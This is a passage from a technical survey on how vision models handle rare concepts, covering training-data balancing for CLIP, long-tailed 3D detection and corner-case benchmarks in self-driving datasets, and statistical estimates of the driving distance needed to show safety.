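Suppose the target is 10 for every concept. The candidates include two pictures with ocarinas, none selected yet, and 900 with dogs, eight of them already selected. An ocarina alone scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, a dog alone scores about 0.2, and a picture with both scores about 0.85, so the algorithm takes the ocarina alone first. Once a concept exceeds its target, the algorithm rejects every remaining picture that contains it, so it can also lose a rare object that shares a picture with a common one.

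For a CLIP model trained on 128 million examples, which is very little by CLIP's standards, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 5.1% to 7.5%, and on ImageNet from 17.3% to 21.9%. That is a relative gain of nearly half on rare concepts, but the model still misclassifies more than nine in ten images of them. Accuracy on common classes didn't seem to fall, though in a few set-ups accuracy on scenes dropped by less than half a percentage point.

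The drawback is repetition. The algorithm rejects four-fifths of the candidates, so in the worst case it would choose the same 25.6 million pairs five times each. When Ghosh and colleagues trained ten times longer, those pairs could repeat up to 50 times, and the advantage over random sampling shrank.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed cap of 70,000 pictures per concept, modelled on MetaCLIP. The capped model scored 5.3% on "Let It Wag!", hardly more than with random sampling, and its average over all the classification tests was lower. They attribute the difference between the two methods to choosing pictures during training. But their batches were also much more evenly balanced than data with such a high cap, and that balance could matter more than when the pictures were chosen.

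### Balancing without a list

Liang and colleagues tested the two separately with DynamiCS, their method of drawing more evenly from clusters of similar pictures. They trained models on half of a filtered dataset at a time, choosing that half either at random or by cluster, and either once or afresh for every pass. These are the scores on "Let It Wag!":

| | Same half every pass | New half every pass |
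|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.5% | 36.2% |
| By cluster | 43.7% | 46.5% |

Balancing added 8 to 10 points, and fresh selection added 1 to 3. Fresh selection helps more when combined with balancing, perhaps because a new draw from a large cluster includes pictures that the previous draw left out.

On LAION-400M, DynamiCS used about 3% of the computing time of ordinary full-scale training and scored 6.4 points higher on rare concepts and 0.4 points higher on ImageNet. Much of the reduction in computing time comes from training mostly on small pictures. Computing and clustering the image vectors takes extra time (24 GPU-hours for the filtered dataset, compared with 95 for the shortest full training run), but developers can reuse the clusters.

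Liang and colleagues found that balancing the training data caused a negligible loss of accuracy on ImageNet's most frequent classes, even compared with a model that had processed twice as many examples. But accuracy on a test of car models fell from 83.7% with random selection to 74.7% with balancing, while accuracy on bird species rose from 50.7% to 65.2%. On LAION-400M, the balanced model was also 5 percentage points less accurate on cars than a model trained for equally long without balancing.

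A likely reason is that the method balances images by appearance, so it doesn't favor a rare concept that looks like common ones. Every picture in a cluster is equally likely to be selected. Cars are common on the web and look alike, so most of them probably fall into large clusters, where the algorithm discards pictures of an obscure 2011 sedan at the same rate as those of a popular one. If this explanation is right, smaller clusters might help with cars, but Liang and colleagues merged similar clusters because doing so improved ImageNet accuracy.

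### Changing the captions

In the earlier table, the model trained on LAION-400M with rewritten captions scored highest on rare concepts. It scored 9.3 points higher than the model trained on the original captions, with no new images and no attempt to balance the data across concepts. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that CLIP depends less on class frequency when captions carry more information.

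The benefit depends on who or what writes the captions. Liang and colleagues also report on HQ-CLIP, a model trained on captions that a vision-language model generated. It scored 70.6% on ImageNet but 38.2% on "Let It Wag!". A model trained on a similar filtered dataset with the original captions scored 68.7% and 42.4%, after processing less than half as many examples. A captioning model that doesn't recognise a night snake will presumably write "a snake", so the new caption no longer names the species. Ghosh and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving their captioning model the original caption and a list of detected concepts. Their new captions raised accuracy by 4.4 points on ImageNet but only 0.8 on "Let It Wag!".

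### Collecting only what is on a list

A targeted search can also produce an entire training set. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes EntityNet, a set of 33 million images collected by searching for entities listed in a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them). The table compares a small CLIP network trained on EntityNet with the same network trained on two much larger datasets.

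| Training data | Images | ImageNet | 1,010 species from iNaturalist | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityNet | 33 million | 61.5% | 38.3% | 79.5% |
| OpenAI's private data | 400 million | 63.4% | 10.9% | 51.8% |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion | 69.2% | 16.7% | 73.8% |

EntityNet is clearly a better choice than DataComp for identifying species. It more than doubles DataComp's accuracy on the iNaturalist species with about a fortieth of the images. It is nearly 8 points worse on ImageNet, but part of that gap must come from its training, which used less than a twentieth of the computation.

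### Using a more common name

Most people who use a model cannot retrain it. Parashar and colleagues developed two fixes that leave the model unchanged. They call the method REAL, for retrieval-augmented learning.

The cheaper version, REAL-Prompt, only changes the class names:

1. ChatGPT lists other names for each class.
2. A program counts how often each name appears in LAION's captions.
3. CLIP's text network removes any name that is closer to another class on the list than to its own. ChatGPT offered "big cat" for "tiger", for example, which could be confused with ImageNet's "tabby cat".
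4. The most frequent remaining name replaces the original one in prompts such as "a photo of a cash machine", which becomes "a photo of an ATM".

This raised average accuracy on eight datasets from 62.6% to 66.0%, for about ten cents of ChatGPT use per thousand classes. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on flowers, 6.0 on satellite images and 5.4 on textures, and these three datasets account for over 70% of the average improvement. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 0.7 points.

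So CLIP could already recognise some of these things, but under a different name. The method does not help with a concept that has only one common name or is rare under all its names. The method also works for image generators. When prompted with "thorn apple", the name of a flower, Stable Diffusion XL drew an apple with thorns, but it drew the flower when prompted with "datura".

### Five hundred retrieved pictures per class

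The second version, REAL-Linear, goes back to the pretraining data for examples:

1. A program finds captions in LAION that contain any of a class's names.
2. It ranks them by how similar their text vectors are to the average vector of those names, and downloads up to 500 of the corresponding pictures.
3. CLIP turns the pictures into vectors without any change to its own weights.
4. A linear classifier, which starts from the text vectors of the class names, trains on the picture vectors and the name vectors together.
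5. The final classifier adds its weights to those of the REAL-Prompt classifier: W_final = W + W_names.

Average accuracy on the eight datasets rose to 67.8%. Searching with synonyms matters here as well, because the original names alone gave 64.2%. The text also helps. On nine datasets, the full method averaged 68.5%, while a classifier trained on the pictures alone averaged about 62%, no better than CLIP with its ordinary prompts. The class names keep the classifier from fitting the web pictures too closely, which matters because those pictures can differ a lot from the test pictures.

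The pictures didn't help much with unusual settings. On ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fooled older classifiers, accuracy rose only from 21.7% to 22.7%. The 500 best-matching captions for a class probably belong mostly to ordinary pictures of it.

Comparing head and tail accuracies, each averaged over nine datasets, shows whether REAL helped rare classes more than common ones. The tail is again the least frequent 20% of each dataset's classes.

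| CLIP model trained on | Method | Head | Tail | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ordinary prompts | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 |
| LAION-400M | REAL-Prompt | 67.8% | 56.9% | 10.9 |
| LAION-400M | REAL-Linear | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 |
| LAION-2B | ordinary prompts | 68.6% | 58.4% | 10.2 |
| LAION-2B | REAL-Prompt | 69.8% | 61.8% | 8.0 |
| LAION-2B | REAL-Linear | 76.2% | 63.6% | 12.6 |

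Better names narrowed the gap, while the retrieved pictures widened it because common classes gained more. On ImageNet alone, both versions narrowed it slightly.

Part of the widening comes from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with ten classes, so its tail has only two. LAION contains few satellite images. The search found at most one satellite image each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation", and the ones it found for EuroSAT's classes were much sharper than the test images. With REAL-Linear, EuroSAT's tail accuracy fell from 23.9% to 19.2% for the LAION-400M model and from 38.1% to 22.0% for the LAION-2B model.

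Averaged over the eight datasets other than EuroSAT, the gap still widens with LAION-400M, from 9.7 to 12.2 points, but narrows with LAION-2B, from 9.6 to 7.4. For aircraft, tail accuracy rose by only 1.6 points with LAION-400M but by 14 with LAION-2B. This makes sense if a rare aircraft has only a handful of captions in the smaller collection and enough in the larger one, since retrieval can balance the classes only when the collection holds enough pictures of the rare ones.

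### Multimodal language models

Zhang and colleagues found that further training on ImageNet's labelled pictures removed the link between LLaVA's accuracy and class frequency. But ImageNet has nearly 1,300 training pictures per class, far more than anyone is likely to have for a rare concept.

Developers can also balance a multimodal model's training pictures without labels. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* weighted each picture by the inverse frequencies of the concepts that a CLIP-style model had assigned to it. If one concept has a hundredth as many pictures as another, each of its pictures gets about a hundred times as much weight.

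### Generated pictures

With an image generator, developers can choose how often each concept appears in the training data, for example by making as many pictures of ocarinas as of dogs. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) describes training on generated pictures, with captions written for concepts drawn from existing lists. Names from ImageNet's thousand classes made up 47% of the draws, aircraft, cars and food 5% each, and flowers 3%. Most of the rest came from a larger version of ImageNet and from lists of scenes.

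But generators often draw rare concepts badly, and more pictures of a wrongly drawn ocarina won't help a classifier recognize real ones. Even for ordinary classes, synthetic pairs were less useful than web pairs in the earlier comparison of CLIP models. That comparison didn't test rare classes separately, and they have fewer real pictures to use instead. A few hundred decent generated pictures might still help a classifier trained on only five real pictures of night snakes. Renaming a concept before generating pictures of it, as with "datura", would be an easy first step.

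### Looking up examples at the time of use

A system can also keep a store of labelled pictures. When it receives a new picture, it finds the stored pictures with the closest vectors and uses their labels to help choose the answer. Adding a concept requires only a few labelled pictures of it in the store, with no training.

REAL searches before training, so its results are only indirect evidence about this approach. They suggest that the store could be small, since 100 pictures per class gave 67.6% on nine datasets, compared with 68.5% for 500. They also suggest that the system should still compare the new picture with the class names, because the classifier trained on pictures alone did much worse. For EuroSAT's "annual crop", a store filled from LAION would hold at most one picture.

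### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Must someone list the concept? | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| cap per entry, or balanced batches | yes | some in the raw collection |
| balancing by cluster | no | some in the raw collection |
| rewritten captions | no | some with captions that identify the concept |
| targeted collection | yes | some on the web |
| more common name | yes | some in the pretraining data under that name |
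| retrieved pictures | yes | enough for a caption search to find |
| further training of a multimodal model | yes | labelled pictures |
| generated pictures | yes | enough for the generator to have learned the concept |
| lookup at the time of use | yes | a few labelled pictures |

Logit adjustment, last-layer retraining and Group DRO need no new images, but they need class counts, balanced examples and group labels, respectively. None of the remedies works for a concept that has no examples. Most require someone to name the concept, but not all require someone to know beforehand that it's rare. MetaCLIP's algorithm, for example, identifies rare concepts by counting.

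A list can make things worse for a concept that isn't on it. Suppose "night snake" were missing from MetaCLIP's entries, and the raw collection had 40 pictures of night snakes with captions like "night snake on a road". The algorithm would match these captions only to common words such as "snake" and "road". If a match on "snake" gave a picture a 2% chance of being kept and a match on "road" gave it a 0.5% chance, the algorithm would keep about one of the 40 pictures. It would discard any picture whose caption matched no entry.

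Balancing by cluster is the most promising remedy for such a concept because it works without the concept's name. The pictures must look different enough from everything else to form a small cluster, which is more likely for an ocarina than for one kind of brown snake among many. Rewriting captions could also help if the new captions keep the unusual word.

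## How do driving datasets find and test rare objects?

Most remedies for rare concepts start from a list of names, but a self-driving car will eventually meet something that nobody listed. Its perception system turns data from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and sometimes radar into a description of the car's surroundings. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) divides this work into object-level and point-level tasks. In an object-level task, the system draws a box around each road user and names its class, and may also track the object and predict its movement. A three-dimensional box typically consists of seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. In a point-level task, the system assigns a class to each lidar point.

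Knowing an object's class is useful because a child, for example, may behave differently from an adult. But knowing its location is useful even when the class is wrong. A car can still brake for a runaway tyre that it reports as an unknown obstacle, but may hit the tyre if it reports nothing because "tyre" isn't one of its classes. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that mistaking a child for an adult is better than missing the child. They also consider whether detecting the adult who is usually pushing a stroller might be enough, which fails when the stroller is unattended.

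### Half a million cars and 49 ambulances

nuScenes is a standard driving dataset with 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Annotators boxed the objects in two frames per second, using 23 classes. A data card titled *NuScenes Dataset* lists 493,322 boxes for cars and 49 for ambulances, which agrees with the ratio of about 10,000 to 1 in the original paper, *nuScenes* (2019). (Scale AI's *nuScenes by Motional*, a page by the company that did the labelling, gives the same counts for most of the largest classes. Its count for traffic cones is identical to the one for adults and is probably a copying error.)

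The number of different objects is much smaller than the number of boxes. Each scene has about 40 labelled frames, so one ambulance that stays in view can account for about 40 boxes. The 49 ambulance boxes could show as few as two ambulances, and the 1,072 stroller boxes as few as 27 strollers.

The official nuScenes benchmark doesn't score most of these rare classes separately. It uses ten classes, leaves out strollers, and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". Adults make up about 95% of the pedestrian boxes, so a detector could miss every child and still score well. Peri and colleagues therefore retrained existing detectors on 18 classes and scored each class separately.

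They used average precision (AP), which combines precision (the share of a detector's boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that it finds). A box counts as correct if it has the right class label and its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.

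A detector can find every object and still have a low AP. If it finds every stroller, but at every confidence level nine out of ten things it labels as strollers are something else, its precision is 10%, so its AP is 10.

The next table combines the box counts with results from *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), whose comparison now includes detectors from 2026. CMT is a 2023 detector that learns from camera and lidar data together. MMLF, the paper's own method, combines the outputs of two separate detectors.

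| Class | Boxes in nuScenes | CMT, AP | MMLF, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 493,322 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| adult | 208,240 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| traffic cone | 97,959 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| truck | 88,519 | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| construction vehicle | 14,671 | 36.9 | 40.0 |
| motorcycle | 12,617 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| bicycle | 11,859 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| construction worker | 9,161 | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| debris | 3,016 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
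| child | 2,066 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| stroller | 1,072 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| police officer | 727 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| emergency vehicle | 687 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| personal mobility device | 395 | 4.1 | 42.3 |

CMT fails on nearly every class with fewer than 5,000 boxes. Above that, frequency predicts performance less well. Trucks, for example, have seven times as many boxes as bicycles but a slightly lower AP. Many of the rare classes are also small, which makes them harder to detect, but CMT scored only 6.9 on emergency vehicles, which are large.

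The lidar detector CenterPoint scored 3.5 mAP on the rare classes in nuScenes and 30.2 on those in Argoverse 2. Ma and colleagues think it scored higher on Argoverse 2 because that dataset has more examples of each rare class, though the two datasets also have different classes.

### Lidar can locate objects that it can't name

A lidar sensor registers an object whether or not anyone has named it, so lidar might make detection less dependent on class frequency. The table below shows how far this is true in nuScenes. "Common" classes have more than 50,000 boxes and "rare" ones fewer than 5,000.

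| Detector | Sensors | Common, mAP | Rare, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseBEV | cameras | 54.9 | 4.7 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CMT | both | 79.9 | 4.8 |
| CCF | both | 79.8 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D | both | 79.9 | 27.6 |
| MMLF | both | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| MMLF with perfect image labels | both | 85.9 | 73.6 |

Lidar greatly improved detection of common classes but hardly helped with rare ones, and the last row suggests why. When Ma and colleagues replaced the output of MMLF's image detector with the true boxes and labels, mAP on the rare classes rose to 73.6. MMLF takes all its three-dimensional positions from CenterPoint, so CenterPoint must have located most of the rare objects but misclassified them. Class frequency affects how well CenterPoint locates objects much less than how well it classifies them.

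The detectors mostly mistook rare kinds of pedestrian for adults and rare kinds of vehicle for cars, as one would expect from a bias towards common classes. Strollers are also hard to recognise from a few laser points, even for people.

Peri and colleagues reduced these errors in three steps. CenterPoint originally had separate output layers for groups of similarly shaped classes, such as pedestrians and traffic cones. Giving all classes one shared set of layers raised AP for strollers from 0.1 to 4.3. Training the detector to predict broader classes as well ("pedestrian" and "object" for a stroller) raised it to 8.7. Finally, discarding every lidar box with no camera detection nearby raised it to 31.6. The camera detector performed poorly on its own, at 2.9 mAP on the rare classes, but its detections could be used to identify which of the lidar detector's strollers were false.

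MMLF replaces that camera detector with one that draws flat boxes on the picture, which is an easier task and has more training data. It projects the lidar boxes onto the picture and matches them with the camera's boxes. If the two detectors disagree about the class, MMLF keeps the lidar's box and the camera's label. If they agree, it combines their probabilities for class c:

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) · p(c | lidar) / p(c)

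Each detector's probability already reflects how common the class is, so multiplying them would count the class frequency twice. Dividing by p(c) removes one of the two. Suppose 1% of objects are strollers, and for a certain object the camera detector gives "stroller" a probability of 20% and the lidar detector 10%. The formula gives 0.2 · 0.1 / 0.01 = 2 for "stroller" and 0.8 · 0.9 / 0.99 ≈ 0.73 for everything else, so the combined probability is about 73%. Both detectors doubted that it was a stroller, but both found it far more likely than usual. (The formula assumes that the two readings are independent once the class is known.)

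On the rare classes, adding the image detector to CenterPoint raised mAP from 4.3 to 16.9, and training that detector on more images raised it to 23.5. Adjusting the confidence scores and using the formula added another 5.7 points. That last gain may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues tuned both steps on validation data and reported results on nuScenes' validation set.

So most of the improvement comes from better recognition in the camera image, and some comes from rare objects in other datasets. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using an image detector trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs. *SemLT3D* (2026) describes a camera-only detector that uses knowledge from CLIP. These methods make a detector less dependent on class frequencies in the driving data but more dependent on class frequencies in web data, where many classes are also rare.

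The rank correlation between box count and AP, calculated across the 18 classes from the published APs, roughly measures how much each method depends on frequency. It is 0.89 for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, 0.87 for CMT and 0.76 for MMLF. With only 18 classes, the differences between methods could be due to chance, but they fit the other results.

MMLF also discards any camera detection without a matching lidar box, which is a weakness for safety. It does this because lidar rarely misses objects, but Yang and colleagues object that lidar does miss small or distant ones. FOMO-3D keeps unmatched camera detections and estimates their distance. MMLF still scores slightly higher than FOMO-3D, but at more than 30 metres MMLF's AP is 1.5 for children and 0.0 for police officers. It also dropped some cars that the camera detector had found behind other objects.

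Radar might help at long range, because the radars in nuScenes reach up to 200 metres, much farther than the lidar. They also measure speed, so they could detect a moving object of any class, but radar would probably give even less information than lidar about what the object is. None of the detectors in Ma and colleagues' comparison uses radar, so its effect on rare classes is still unknown.

### Giving partial credit

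Ordinary AP treats all wrong labels alike. Peri and colleagues added a hierarchical version that penalises mistakes between related classes less. When scoring "child", it ignores a "child" box around an adult instead of counting it as a false positive, but it still penalises one around a traffic cone. Under this metric, MMLF's AP for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7.

Hierarchical AP only partly serves its purpose. If a detector labels a child as an adult, the child still counts as missed in the score for the "child" class. For planning, it would also be useful to know how often the detector finds a child under any label, but hierarchical AP doesn't measure that.

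### Kinds of corner case

A corner case is a situation that a perception system may not be prepared for. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, using a classification that Breitenstein and colleagues published in 2020. The examples below are illustrative.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| pixel | the camera signal | low sun blinds the camera, or mud covers part of the lens |
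| domain | the surroundings as a whole | a system that learned in dry, sunny cities drives through snow |
| object | the object itself | a sofa lies in the lane |
| scene | the number or position of familiar objects | marathon runners fill the road |
| scenario | a sequence of events | a child runs out from behind a parked van |

Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues extended the scheme to lidar and radar in 2021 and added cases that arise from the learning method itself. The object level corresponds to rare concepts, and the domain and scene levels largely to rare settings and combinations. More training images of rare objects, such as sofas on the road, wouldn't fix failures caused by a muddy lens.

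Researchers disagree about what counts as a corner case. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) requires an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location, so a sofa on the pavement might not qualify. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases as regions of the training data where examples are sparse. It considers scenario-level cases, such as a child emerging from behind a van, less useful for judging perception, because the child may look ordinary once visible and the difficulty is that the car has little time to react.

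The 2025 definition fits the study of frequency well, but it excludes failures in common situations, which made up most of the failures in the earlier study of navigation on city streets.

### How CODA collected dogs, tyres and traffic cones

Someone who wants to test a detector on rare objects first has to find them. For *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), researchers searched three driving datasets with more than a million scenes in total. They looked for objects that could block the car's path and that were either outside the usual classes or unusual examples of them. Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a dataset from Chinese cities, which they searched as follows:

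1. A program removes lidar points at ground level and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It projects each group onto the camera picture and draws a box around it, leaving out groups that are very small or far away.
3. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, identifies the background. The program discards boxes that mostly contain buildings, vegetation or other background.
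4. An ordinary detector looks for common road users, and the program discards boxes that overlap with its detections.
5. People check what is left, correct the boxes and label the objects.

The first step uses simple geometry. Take two neighbouring laser beams that are an angle α apart and hit points at distances d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is the longer. The angle at the farther point, between its beam and the line to the other point, is

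θ = arctan [d₂ · sin α / (d₁ − d₂ · cos α)]

If α is a third of a degree, points at 10.02 and 10 metres give θ ≈ 71°, and the program assigns them to the same object. Points at 15 and 10 metres give θ ≈ 0.7°, so they probably belong to different objects.

Steps 1 to 4 reduced the million ONCE scenes to about a tenth, from which people selected 1,057. With scenes from the other two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects. The objects belong to 34 classes in seven broad groups: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, traffic facilities, obstructions and miscellaneous objects.

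This search can miss several kinds of object. It may remove flat objects along with the ground points. If the segmentation network labels a fallen tree as vegetation, step 3 discards it, and if the detector mistakes a strange vehicle for a car, step 4 removes it.

Li and colleagues scored detectors by mean average recall (mAR). An object counts as found if the detector's box overlaps enough with the labelled box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average recall is usually the share of objects found, averaged over a range of overlap requirements, and mAR also averages over classes. Recall suits CODA because the labels cover only corner cases, so a correct box around an ordinary car would lower precision.

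The best ordinary detector scored 12.8%. Li and colleagues report drops of 30 to 50% compared with common driving datasets, presumably in percentage points. A detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown" did somewhat better in some cases, but no method found the new objects consistently.

The low scores partly result from how the researchers built the test. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the usual list, and a detector with a fixed list can't label a dog if "dog" isn't on it. Step 4 also removed objects that one detector could already recognise, a selection similar to ImageNet-A's. The results still matter for safety, because a car with such a detector would not detect the dog, but they don't measure how accuracy changes with frequency.

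Whether an object counts as "new" also depends on which classes a dataset labels. Traffic cones and barriers make up most of CODA's corner cases because Li and colleagues took their common classes from SODA10M, which labels neither. nuScenes has nearly 98,000 boxes for traffic cones, and CMT detects them well. A low score on cones therefore reflects what the detector's developers chose to label.

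### Marking pixels as unknown

Some benchmarks don't ask what an unfamiliar object is, only which pixels belong to it. A segmentation network gives pixel x a probability p_k(x) for every class k on its list, and a simple anomaly score is

a(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

If the network gives a pixel a 97% probability of being "road", the score is 0.03. If its best guess is "car" at 30%, the score is 0.7, and the system can mark the pixel as unknown. The method fails when the network is confidently wrong, for example when it labels a grey box on the road as "road" with 97% probability.

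The benchmarks obtain unknown objects in different ways. According to Li and colleagues, Lost and Found shows small objects in staged scenes, and Fishyscapes pastes objects from the web onto street photographs. BDD-Anomaly treats trains and motorcycles as unknown. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses real photographs and has one test for unusual objects anywhere in the picture and another for obstacles on the road.

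Staged scenes are realistic but include few kinds of object. If objects are pasted into images instead, a network can learn to detect the pasting, as CLIP may have done in Qu and Xie's fine-tuning experiment. Motorcycles are plentiful and easy to photograph, but they look like bicycles, so they are a poor substitute for a rare object such as a sofa.

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan both use two pixel-level scores. One is average precision (AP), with each pixel counted as a detection. The other, FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that the system wrongly marks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Even at an FPR95 of 1%, most of the marked pixels can be wrong, and a car that braked for all of them would stop constantly. For example, if an object covers 2,000 pixels in a picture of 2 million, the system marks 1,900 of the object's pixels and about 20,000 normal ones,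 so only about 9% of the marked pixels belong to the object.

Large objects also dominate these scores because they have more pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore adds scores that weight every object equally, whether it is a small box on the road or a cow.

### Searching fleet logs

Companies with test fleets record much more driving than people can label, so they need ways to pick out the useful moments. One way is to run two models on the same recording and keep the scenes where they disagree. CODA's search works like this, looking for objects that the lidar registers but the camera detector doesn't recognise.

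Disagreement can't reveal an object that both models miss. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of strollers. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%, and they disagree on 32%. But models trained on the same data tend to miss the same objects. If both miss 15%, they disagree on only 10%, and most of the missed strollers stay hidden. Models that use different sensors should share fewer errors than two camera models.

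Text search uses a model such as CLIP to find the recorded pictures that best match a phrase such as "a person in a wheelchair". It's quick and needs no new labels, but it only finds what somebody thinks to look for, and it works worst for concepts that the search model learned badly. It could also miss a distant wheelchair, which may barely change the vector that the model computes for a whole street scene. Searching crops of the picture would help.

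A trigger is a rule that makes the vehicle save sensor data around an event, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking control. Triggers capture moments that affected driving, including ones nobody could have described in advance, but they miss any object that caused no reaction. If a system fails to detect debris beside the lane and passes it safely, no event sets off the trigger, even though the same perception failure could be dangerous if the debris were in the lane.

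Class counts don't reveal rare examples of common classes, such as very large vehicles. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) reports that even detectors trained on fully labelled data did much worse on these examples. The usual measures of uncertainty can also miss them, because they are based on class probabilities, and a detector may give "vehicle" a high probability but still get the bounding box wrong. In an experiment on Waymo's driving data, labelling 3% of the unlabelled data, chosen for rarity, greatly improved performance on rare examples.

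Developers can also generate examples of rare objects. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates matching camera and lidar data for new objects and keeps those that pass checks of their appearance and shape. The added data improved detection of rare classes on the nuScenes and Lyft driving datasets. The method requires knowing which classes are rare, so it can't replace a search for unknown objects.

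### Waymo's long-tail driving test

Some newer systems plan a path directly from camera images, without first producing a list of boxes. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) tests them on 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours, showing situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, collecting 12 hours takes at least 40,000 hours of driving. According to *HERMES* (2026), the segments include vulnerable road users, hidden objects and odd behaviour by others, so they cover the scene and scenario levels as well as rare objects.

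The main metric is the Rater Feedback Score. People rate several possible paths for each situation, and a system scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. Measuring only the distance from the human driver's path would penalise a system for safely passing an obstacle on the other side.

Multimodal language models are natural candidates for this test because they have learned about many rare things from the web. *HERMES*, for example, describes a driving system that uses vision-language models, with extra labels for the long-tail situations in Waymo's data. But the Rater Feedback Score doesn't show whether such a model recognised the object, because a system that slows for a stroller would get the same score as one that slows for an unidentified obstacle if both followed the same path. CODA would test recognition more directly, but its published results are from 2022 and don't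 include these models.

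## How much driving would be needed to see enough rare cases?

A fleet that drives far enough will eventually encounter even objects that nobody listed. How far it must drive depends on the goal, because showing that an event is rare can take far fewer miles than collecting training examples of every rare object.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a certain event, such as hitting an object that it failed to detect. If the event has a chance p of happening in any given mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of n miles without it is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still fits the record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

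(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 million miles without the event, its rate is probably below one in 10 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning to ask how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

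That figure applies only if nobody dies during the test. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the distance rises to 435 million miles. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

In 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, far short of these distances. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million-mile threshold. At the 2015 death rate of 1.12 per 100 million miles, which RAND cites elsewhere, the threshold is 267 million miles, and Waymo has passed it.

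But this doesn't mean Waymo has passed the test. It doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total also combines many versions of the software, while the rule of three assumes a constant rate. And the national death rate covers every kind of road, including many unlike the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

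More frequent outcomes are easier to measure. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three crashes instead of the expected 58. Waymo made the comparison itself, although it publishes the data. The comparison measures how safely the whole system drives, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the system recognises rare objects.

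### A thousand examples of one object

If a car meets a certain kind of object once in a million miles, collecting 1,000 examples takes about a billion miles, counting each encounter once however many frames it produces. Waymo's fleet would have met such an object about 271 times by June 2026. At 4 million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update, driving a billion miles takes nearly five years. Even 1,000 examples may not be enough, because forecasts from log-linear curves are so uncertain.

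Looking for many kinds of rare object at once hardly increases the driving needed, because the same miles count for all of them. If 10,000 kinds of object each turn up once in a million miles, a billion miles yields about 1,000 examples of each. Some kinds will fall short by chance, but about 15% more driving would probably bring all of them up to 1,000. The labelling increases much more, from about 1,000 encounters for one kind to about 10 million for all 10,000.

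The distance does grow when adding more kinds of object makes each kind rarer. In the table below, a car meets some rare object every 10,000 miles, and only the number of kinds changes.

| Kinds of rare object | Miles between encounters with one kind | Miles for 1,000 examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 10 trillion |

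Waymo would need about 480 years to drive 100 billion miles at 4 million miles a week. Ten trillion miles is more than three years of all driving in the United States.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, applied similar arithmetic to fixing faults. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined a car that has an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles and asked what a billion miles of testing would achieve. If surprise i occurs at a rate of λ_i per mile, and developers fix every surprise they see in N miles, the expected rate of the remaining ones is

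Σ_i λ_i · e^(−λ_i · N)

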